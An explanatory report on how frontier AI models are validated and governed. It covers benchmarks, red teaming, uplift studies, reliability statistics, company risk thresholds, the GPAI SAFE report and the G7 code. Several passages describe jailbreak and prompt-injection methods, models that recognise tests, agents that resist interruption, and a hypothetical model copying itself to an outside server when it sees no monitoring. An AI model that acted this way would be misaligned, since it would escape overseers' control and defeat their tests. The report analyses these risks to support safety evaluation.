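# Validation and governance recommendations for frontier AI and large language models

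## What it means to validate a frontier model

Validating an AI model means gathering evidence that it is fit and safe enough for a stated use or release. The evidence can come from tests of the model, audits of the company behind it, or both. Validation is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because nobody can list all their uses beforehand. Most are large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text) or are built on one. The same model will draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and might also help somebody plan a cyberattack. Since 2023, companies, governments and expert groups have proposed ways of checking such models before release, but they disagree about who should do the checking, how much access the checkers should have, and what should happen when a model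 does badly.

Validation differs from verification, which in arms control means checking whether a party did what it declared. An inspector verifies a government's declaration by comparing it with the uranium in a store, but the plant can be unsafe even if the two match. The AI counterpart would be checking a developer's statement of how much computing power it used, an idea discussed later with the United Nations proposals. Validating a model means assessing whether it is safe enough for a particular use. This is a separate task because a developer can run every test it promised, report every result truthfully, and still release a dangerous model.

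### Model and system

Strictly speaking, a model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights that turns an input into an output. People use the model as part of a system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, filters that block some questions and answers, tools such as a web browser, rules about who may have an account, and monitoring for abuse.

A result for the system may not hold for the model, or vice versa. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, guards against help with chemical and biological weapons partly through classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations, and exempts some trusted users from them (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Testing through the public product measures Claude and its classifiers together, but a thief who copies the weights gets only Claude. Anthropic therefore recommends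 that developers argue for safety against both product use and theft. Connecting a model to other tools can also add danger, since a model that can only describe an attack on a network may be able to carry one out once somebody gives it access to a terminal.

### The methods

The cheapest method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports that Anthropic ran the biology benchmark LAB-Bench on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Benchmark scores are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but harder to interpret. The model may recognise questions that were in its training data, and some answer keys are wrong (the test failures of 2026 include examples). Even a valid score on biology questions does not show whether the model could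 help someone make anything.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, when testers push it to do its best. Anthropic, for example, tested how well a Claude model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers often use a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal would hide whether the model can do the task.

A safeguard evaluation tests refusals, filters and monitoring. Business Standard described a method that Anthropic published in November 2026, in which one AI model plays the user and the model under test answers over many turns. In one scenario, the user wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The conversation as a whole is a romance scam, but a test made of single questions would miss this because each question looks harmless. The model fails the run if it gives a single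 inappropriate answer. A model can also score perfectly on refusal rates by refusing everything, including a frightened person who asks about suicide and needs a humane reply, so a good safeguard evaluation counts needless refusals too.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or behave harmfully, and testers use it both within safeguard evaluations and on its own. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. It has also built an automated red-teaming system, and it compared the jailbreaks this system found with those from bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic declared that it had met its own goal of having an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty hunters together, based on a comparison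 it ran and graded itself.

Human uplift studies test whether people with the model do better than people without it. In a simple design, experimenters randomly give half of a group of novices the internet and the other half the internet plus the model, then count how many in each half complete a laboratory protocol. METR records that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured uplift depends heavily on what tools the comparison group has. OpenAI defines dangerous help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and under Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the comparison group can use the best models of 2023. If experimenters instead compared each new model with the previous year's, every study could show a small uplift even as the total grew large.

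An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it may include tests. METR acted as an outside evaluator, meaning one the developer does not own, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a good deal of other non-public data, so METR had much more evidence than the public report alone would have provided. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

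The most ambitious method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one in its treatment of misalignment, meaning aims or habits in a model that its developer did not intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training methods in use and direct assessment of the models. Individually, none of the four supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that is good at recognising tests, an ability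 testers call evaluation awareness, might undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour.

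### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers put 300 harmful requests to a model with its safeguards on, and it refuses all 300. How often might it still fail?

Call the true failure rate $p$. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. For 95% confidence, the testers look for the failure rate at which a run this lucky would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.0099$, or about 1%. There is a shortcut. Take logarithms of both sides, note that $\ln(0.05)$ is very nearly $-3$ and that $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$ when $p$ is small, and the answer for any number of clean trials $n$ is

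$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the rule of three, if a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, so a million similar uses could still produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the testers cannot yet rule out 1%. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million clean trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

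The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions match real use. Testers can easily break the first assumption without noticing. If they wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 300 trials may carry little more information than 30, and the result would then be about 3/30, or 10%, instead of 3/300, or 1%. The second assumption fails when testers write tidier English than users do, or when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

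Adversaries deliberately break both assumptions behind the rule of three. Ordinary users encounter failures at random, but an attacker searches for a wording that works, then reuses and shares it, so the model's failure rate for that attacker rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed through persistence. If a model fails at random in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of getting through at least once. The rule of three is therefore a reasonable guide to accidents but a poor one to misuse, for which it is more useful to know how long a skilled red team needed to find a way in.

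### From a test to a decision

A test result can be used to make a decision only if someone has said beforehand what it would mean. Most company frameworks start from a threat, a plausible path from the model to serious harm. The developer then sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk that triggers a stated response. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares this to defining a heatwave, where temperature is continuous but people need a cutoff to act. The test, the result and the release decision come after the threshold is set.

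OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the whole chain from threat to decision. The threat was cyberattack, and the threshold was the level OpenAI labels Critical. As summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or mount sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI ran its first pre-deployment tests (those done before public release or use inside the company) and announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it paused the work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's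 *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI decided to prepare a release with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI made that finding conditional, saying Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". Bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning is called elicitation. A model that fails to break into a server in one attempt with no tools may succeed in fifty attempts with a debugger. A low score on a capability evaluation is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and a careless tester can produce a low score for almost any model. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it compared.

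Developers can also determine that they have met a threshold from a forecast, without a test result. Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would give $9^2$, an 81-fold gain. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model,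 Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with uncertainty, had not reached the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a regulator who waited for a released model to test positive would have missed the determination.

### Where the thresholds came from

METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable"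 unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if it reached them. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

That last promise is strong, but the companies kept control of nearly everything it depends on. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They consider the results of outside evaluations, also as appropriate, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. The text contains no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said regulation would have to accompany them. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds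 of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

Compliance was partial. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research.

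The three best-known frameworks have since moved in different directions. In the version of its framework that METR examined, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also promises to have safeguards in place during development. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal, August 2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the document because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

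Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards earlier. The same revision raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals.

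Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now publishes one list of what it plans to do regardless of others and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will treat the change as an excuse, and notes that the new public risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

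Later in the year, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work first, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a developer may slow down without an outside order, though in this case Anthropic also chose the standard and the length of the pause. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block a release.

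Proposals to take some of these decisions away from the company vary widely. They can be compared by who recommends the check, who the recommendation is for (developers, governments or buyers of AI systems), what the checkers examine (the bare model, the finished system or only the company's paperwork), and what follows from a bad result. The consequences can range from a paragraph in a report to a ban on release.

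## The expert report on model validation for the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of governments that promotes the responsible use of AI and takes advice from more than 500 experts. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in 2020. In July 2024 it combined with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that had adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined partnership, and Science|Business (2024) reported that ministers hoped to add low- and middle-income countries in particular. The partnership now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Members' delegates meet twice a year in a Plenary, which endorses GPAI's policy outputs.

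GPAI's report on validating models did not go to those members for approval. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the findings of a project called Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). The request for this work came from the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, whose Hiroshima Process also produced a code of conduct for AI developers. According to *SAFE Project*, a history by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's Tokyo centre, the plan was to identify existing safety initiatives, assess how effective and feasible they are, and then present solutions to governments. The centre sent a call to about 400 experts and chose 18. They first met in October 2024 and finished about three months later, at the end of the year.

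Six experts wrote the report, which is dated June 2025 and has a September addendum. According to its disclaimer, they had planned it before GPAI merged with the OECD, so GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve it, and readers should not take it as those members' position. The OECD's *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025), the web page that released the report on 2 September, has a similar notice. The report is therefore non-binding advice to governments from individual experts.

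### Five ways to validate a model

The executive summary gives one line to each of five methods that AI safety institutes, research organisations and developers use to evaluate large language models. The main text does not expand on the list or estimate how well any of the methods works. This is a serious gap in a report on validation, because the methods differ a great deal in what they can establish.

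With mechanistic interpretability, an evaluator looks inside the network for the computations that produce a behaviour. She records the model's internal activity on many prompts and searches for a pattern that goes with some concept, such as "this is a test". Then she suppresses or strengthens the pattern and checks whether the output changes. Without that last step, she has only a correlation. A successful experiment shows that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour on the prompts she tried, but it can't rule out a second mechanism that she missed. The method might expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, which observing its answers can't reliably do. It is still the least mature of the five methods. Researchers can trace individual behaviours, but they have no complete account of a frontier model and no agreed pass mark. Cortés and colleagues describe the method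 as "ensuring" that internal processes can be interpreted and validated, but this is still a research goal that evaluators can't yet certify.

Programmatic trustworthiness is the report's nonstandard term for auditing the data pipelines, training procedures and operating environment. Suppose a developer claims to have removed instructions for growing pathogens from its training data. An auditor would check that the filter ran on every batch, read a sample of what got through, and find out whether anyone added unfiltered data later. This can establish that the developer followed its own procedure, but a model can still be dangerous even if the procedure was faultless. The technique is mature, because auditors have done similar work in finance and software for decades. The criteria are newer, and auditors agree much less about what makes a good training procedure than about what makes good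 accounts.

Performance metrics measure the accuracy, fluency and relevance of a model's outputs, using an answer key or human or automated raters. They are the easiest to produce and show a buyer how a model does on average. Fluency is a poor guide to safety, since a wrong dose of medicine stated in perfect English scores well on it. Averages also mislead. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps independently) may be unacceptable if it fails intermittently, even with a strong average score. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten, while another completes every task nine times out of ten. Both score 90%. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of completing the same task ten times running. An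 evaluator who runs each task once can't tell the two agents apart. The same paper warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, the software that sets the task and records the result. So although the calculations are well established, the metrics are much less mature as measurements of agents.

A failure audit starts from a bad output and works backwards. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends the wrong dose. The auditor recovers the full record, including the prompt, the documents the assistant looked up and the model version, then reruns the case to see how often the error recurs, changing one thing at a time. A nurse may have mistyped the patient's weight, or the assistant may have fetched an outdated leaflet or misread a current one. The audit can establish the cause of a failure, but only if someone has noticed the failure. Engineers have long experience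 with this method too, but it is harder to use when the fault lies in the model, because there is no faulty line of code to find, and retraining may remove the error but introduce another.

The last method, adversarial robustness testing, measures how well a model withstands attack. Testers might hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or use persona modulation, which means getting the model to play a character who would answer a forbidden question. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but if every attack fails, there may still be weaknesses that other testers, or the same testers with more time, would find. Developers and governments routinely use red teams, but there is no standard unit of attacker effort, and results go out of date as people invent new attacks.

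Cortés and colleagues observe that developers choose their own, uncertified techniques, and that some government institutes keep the details of theirs secret so that nobody can game the tests. Secrecy has an obvious cost, since outsiders can't check whether a secret test is any good. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has summarised a compromise called selective disclosure. Evaluators publish what a test is for and how it works, while withholding the dangerous datasets and working attacks. That seems right to me as a division for weapons tests, but it

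 leaves readers relying on the evaluators for the parts they can't see. Doubts about the whole field persist: *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that current evaluations fall short and that experts increasingly agree on this.

### Checking the data

The expert report on model validation for the Global Partnership on AI argues that technical tests are not enough without checks on the data that went into a model and the data it handles in use. It calls for audits that go beyond privacy law and cover the quality, lineage, integrity and veracity of data throughout its life.

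To check quality, an auditor samples records and counts errors, duplicates and missing groups. A medical dataset with few patients over 80, for example, can be accurate in every entry and still produce a model that performs poorly for those patients. Lineage is the record of where a dataset came from, who changed it, and which models were trained on it. If a hospital withdraws its records, the developer can use lineage to identify the affected models. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission. A developer can check this by computing a short digital fingerprint of each file and comparing it with the original fingerprint, since changing even one character changes the fingerprint.

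Veracity, or truth, is the hardest property to check. Cortés and colleagues suggest that data with good provenance and integrity is likely to be truthful. That holds for some sources, such as a well-run laboratory's measurements, but a false document that nobody has altered will still match its fingerprint. For a model trained on a large part of the web, an auditor can only check facts by sampling.

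This partly explains the report's attention to small models, which learn from less data and serve narrower purposes. A company can curate the data for a model that only answers questions about its own products, and test most of what customers will ask. Validation is easier because there is less to validate, but this doesn't help a government that has to decide about a frontier model.

### The problem of access

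Most of these checks require the developer's cooperation. An outsider with an ordinary account can measure performance and try some attacks. Interpretability work requires the weights or something close to them, an audit of training requires internal records, and a failure audit requires logs. If a developer withdraws access, evaluators can run only the shallowest tests.

Cortés and colleagues judged the voluntary American and British tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to be the most suitable approach so far, but noted that it depended on developers' willingness to keep sharing models. They warned that as more countries set up institutes, companies may grant access only where the law requires it, either in their home country or under binding rules such as the EU's. A country with neither a frontier developer nor such a law could end up testing only models already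 on the market.

The report recommends that the institutes coordinate and share information. This would help if an institute with access to a model could pass its results to one without. But an institute that gets early access under a confidentiality agreement may have little freedom to share its results, and it has a reason not to upset the company that gave it access. Legally requiring companies to give evaluators access would be more direct, but the report does not recommend this.

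### The eight recommendations

The foreword mentions ten recommendations that the authors presented to GPAI members at the Paris AI summit. The final chapter has eight, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The table sorts the eight by how much a government could act on them.

| Recommendation | Who should act | What they should do | Test of success | Bearing on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
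| 1. Bridge AI safety and fairness | Governments | Join the two agendas; count risks to individuals and society | None | Indirect, through risk indicators |
| 2. Strengthen international cooperation | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Build a mechanism for deeper evaluations, shared knowledge and incident response | None | Indirect |
| 3. Treat AI safety as the pillar of future society | Nobody named | No specific action | None | None |
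| 4. Protect human creativity as a human right | AI safety institutes | Assess the future of human creativity | None | None |
| 5. Stop free speech becoming radicalisation | Democratic governments | Possibly enforce rules on social media more strictly | None | None |
| 6. Monitor agentic AI more closely | Governments | Challenge companies to stop developing it | None | Direct |
| 7. Make incident reporting system-specific | Nobody named | Track failure rates, time between failures and human reliability | Measures, but no targets | Possible, if someone sets a limit |
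| 8. Aim for standards | Nobody named | Bring AI into line with earlier infrastructure technologies | None | Possible, if standards follow |

Five of the eight recommendations name who should act, but none includes a test of whether it has succeeded. UK AISI's page also summarises advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, that evaluators with limited resources should first settle what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Most of the recommendations would not pass this first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes no solutions, but it gives readers a starting point by identifying which actors are best placed to work on each problem.

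If a government adopted the first recommendation and required risk indicators to count harm to individuals, a model could fail because it rejected qualified job applicants of one ethnic group, even if it stayed below every company threshold for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Cortés and colleagues don't propose an indicator for such harm or say how to weigh it against the risk of a catastrophe.

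Only the sixth recommendation directly concerns whether a company may build or release something. Its title recommends more monitoring, but its text recommends that governments challenge companies to stop, a much bigger step. Its scope is also unclear. The report elsewhere lists automated customer service and supply-chain planning as uses of agents, and the recommendation is presumably not meant to halt all of those.

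Part of the report's case for urgency is that developers have modelled artificial general intelligence on human intelligence, which is biological and seeks to survive, so agents may resist interruption. This is a weak argument, because imitating human reasoning needn't bring a biological drive with it. A better argument for the same worry is that an agent pursuing almost any goal will usually do worse at it if somebody switches it off, so it could have a reason to avoid that without any urge to live. Evaluators can test whether a given agent acts on that reason.

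### Incident reports and time between failures

Cortés and colleagues give the most detail on their seventh recommendation. They want AI safety institutes to work like computer security response teams, which tell one another about attacks and work out remedies. People and organisations would report harmful behaviour, security breaches, discrimination, accidents and near misses to a central platform, which would share the data without identifying details. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had already launched a sharing scheme with more than fifteen companies in 2024, and the OECD was developing an AI Incidents Monitor that uses machine learning to classify real cases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University favours a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

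Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and doing so may expose sensitive information. Reporters also need a common definition of an incident. But the expert report's main criticism is that the reporting platforms are not specific to particular systems. If a database records that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a hospital that uses another product learns little. The expert report calls for enough detail to tell whether the failure came from a person, the data, the model or its software, or the computing environment, as aerospace and nuclear engineers would expect.

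The report suggests building on the status pages where OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies already report on their services. Those pages cover outages, so a model that is running normally but giving wrong answers would appear healthy unless somebody first detected the errors. The report also suggests accelerated life testing, in which engineers run a component hot, for instance, to see years of wear in a few weeks. The method depends on knowing how an hour under stress converts into hours of normal use. Testers can give an agent longer sessions and messier inputs, but there is no accepted conversion for language models.

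The authors also recommend a standard engineering measure, mean time between failures, which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Suppose a group of agents runs for 2,000 hours in all and fails five times:

$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{2000}{5} = 400 \text{ hours}$$

To turn this average into a forecast, an engineer needs an assumption about when failures happen. *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis* (2013) describes a standard one, that failures come from random events whose probability is the same at every moment. The chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is then

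$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-t/\text{MTBF}}$$

For a 40-hour run this is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. An agent has only a 37% chance of running the full 400 hours without failing. For a 99% chance of no failure, the run can last only about four hours, and for 99.9% only 24 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He found that the tasks an agent can finish 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time, and that each further "nine" of reliability divides the length by ten.

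Five failures are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the mean time between failures runs from about 170 to 1,230 hours, so the chance of completing a 40-hour run without failure could be between 79% and 97%. If the agents had not failed at all, the rule of three would give a lower limit of 2,000/3, or about 670 hours, for the mean. A regulator could use these methods to set a rule, such as requiring the supplier of a hospital agent to demonstrate a mean time between failures of at least 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence, before release. With no failures, that would take about 3,000 hours of testing. Unlike the seventh recommendation, such a rule would specify who must do what and how to check compliance.

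The rule would still depend on a constant failure rate, and researchers disagree about whether the rate is constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it accelerates during long runs, and that in one experiment performance collapsed within as few as sixteen steps. Ord argued in a February 2026 blog post that the rate declines as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the rate within a task can be identified from repeated runs of the same task, but not from the usual curves of success against task length.

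A simple case shows how the curves can mislead. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant failure rate averaging one every 10 hours, and half are easy, with a constant rate of one every 1,000 hours. At the start, the pooled rate is about one failure per 20 hours. After 40 hours, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, the survivors are mostly easy ones, and the pooled rate has dropped to about one per 350 hours. The agent seems to have become more reliable, though it hasn't. If the rate is constant, testers with 2,000 hours can use them as well on fifty 40-hour runs as on one long run, but if agents deteriorate as their work piles up, the fifty runs give no information about hour 200.

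These calculations suit random faults, such as a lost connection or a misread table. Attackers make them unreliable, as they do the rule of three. The time between failures might be thousands of hours until somebody publishes a working jailbreak, then drop to minutes. Redundancy, the usual engineering protection, doesn't help much either. If two independent pumps each fail on one day in 100, both fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But two copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one will probably defeat the other.

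The formula doesn't suit deliberate misbehaviour either. A model might copy itself to an outside server only if it found an unguarded password and saw no sign of monitoring. Testers could run it for 2,000 hours without leaving such a password around, record no failures and calculate a reassuring figure. Another 18,000 hours of the same test would improve the figure tenfold without showing what the model would do under those conditions. To find out, testers would have to create the conditions convincingly enough that the model didn't recognise a test.

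### The addendum

The September 2025 addendum is more pessimistic. It states that training difficulties now directly affect how safe and trustworthy models are, and that developers are improving models faster than governments can produce rules.

They begin with data. Good data is scarce, so developers use worse data, knowingly or not, and labelling it takes a lot of human work. They also blame European and American privacy laws for narrowing what models can learn from and pushing developers towards synthetic data. They even link these restrictions to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The addendum cites no studies for this, and models also hallucinate about subjects with plenty of lawful public data. They argue more convincingly that collecting more data may improve predictions but also brings in more private information, more copyrighted work and more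 errors, so a developer can't assume that a bigger dataset is safer.

The report lists several obstacles in the models themselves, namely hallucination, opaque reasoning, and a set of malfunctions that includes "model collapse" and "catastrophic interference". It doesn't define these two terms in that list. Researchers generally use "model collapse" for the decline of models that learn from other models' output, and "catastrophic interference" for a network's loss of old skills when it learns new ones. The operational obstacles in the report include a shortage of people qualified to train models, and instability in generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images or other content and a second tries to spot the fakes. These networks can get stuck producing a few similar outputs, a fault usually called mode collapse. Today's large language models don't work that way, so this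 fault has little bearing on frontier validation.

The passage on agents is stronger. No training set can cover every situation an agent will meet, so failures in unusual cases are close to inevitable. A badly chosen reward can teach an agent to exploit a loophole, and in a system of several agents one mistake can spread to the rest. When an agent harms someone, responsibility could fall on the engineers, the data suppliers or the business that deployed it, and the system's opacity makes it hard to find out which. The passage also predicts that agents will make more and more important decisions with no practical chance for a person to intervene in time. That undermines one of the remedies for risky agents proposed in the main report, which is to keep a human in the loop. If people are too slow to step in, safety has to depend more on validation before release and on automatic limits on what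 an agent can do.

The report proposes further study of which risks originate in training and which remedies would suit both policymakers and industry standards. It also calls for better ways to track data and to detect cultural bias in it. It expresses hope that SAFE would continue as a standing research activity at GPAI, outside its formal projects, partly because companies may not reveal problems fully or in time.

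### The companion report and what came next

SAFE's other report covers risks from artificial general intelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes a searchable database of about 80 articles that link risks to possible solutions. A policymaker worried about loss of control, for example, could look up that risk and follow links to proposed methods for addressing it, with their known limitations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, helped fund the work. The report has the same disclaimer as its companion.

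Hodes and Corruble hope the database will help identify gaps, since a risk with no linked solution may need money or regulation. A missing solution might also mean that the compilers hadn't got to it yet, which is quite likely with only 80 articles. They acknowledge that the database mostly lists solutions and doesn't comprehensively evaluate how well they work. Assessing effectiveness was the second of SAFE's three planned steps, but neither report completes it. A government can use the database to find out that a safeguard exists, but would need its own experts to judge whether to rely on it.

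The database has outlasted the project. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai expanded it under the name GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness). According to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*, a key goal was to integrate it into the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

There is less sign that anyone took up the validation report. NICT's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025) announced both documents, but the Tokyo centre had already ended its SAFE work and planned a new initiative on generative AI. Under the declaration that created the merged partnership (GPAI, 2024), members set work priorities by consensus, so Cortés and colleagues could only suggest a continuation. The key projects listed when ministers met in February 2026 included analysis of agentic AI and more tools for the OECD catalogue, but the list did not mention SAFE (GPAI, 2026).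 The OECD also held an event that month on using its Incidents Monitor to make incident reports compatible across countries. This work overlaps with the report's recommendations, but that isn't evidence of influence, because the OECD was working on the monitor before the report came out.

GPAI is still working on validation. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* is the programme for a meeting on 8 December 2026 about testing, validation, certification and monitoring, with speakers from standards bodies, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and South Korea's AI safety institute. The programme doesn't mention SAFE either, although independent evaluators and certification schemes are on the agenda.

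## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's company reports

The G7 requested the SAFE report through the Hiroshima AI Process, which also produced advice for companies. The G7 began the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, its leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, according to the National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles*. The principles are short statements of aims, such as reducing risks throughout a system's life, and the code adds some detail on how to pursue them. In December, G7 ministers put both into a Comprehensive Policy Framework, with a version of the principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code still applies only to developers of the most advanced systems.

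### Testing under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. The first three contain most of the material relevant to validation. The others include watermarking, research on climate and health, and the protection of copyright.

Before release, developers should combine several testing methods, such as red teaming, and use both internal and "independent external testing". They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before a system goes on the market. They should also fix the problems they find, document the work, and keep records of datasets and decisions so that a tester can trace a fault to its source.

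The G7 lists risks for testers to consider "as appropriate". They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and dangers to health and safety, including those from control of physical systems. The list also covers models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and breaches of privacy, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Most company frameworks are narrower, and few would cover both discrimination and nuclear weapons.

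After release, developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and the G7 encourages them to offer prizes or bounties to outsiders who find weaknesses. For every significant new release, they should publish a report detailing their safety evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red teaming. Under the fourth action, developers should also share evaluation reports with one another and, where appropriate, with public authorities.

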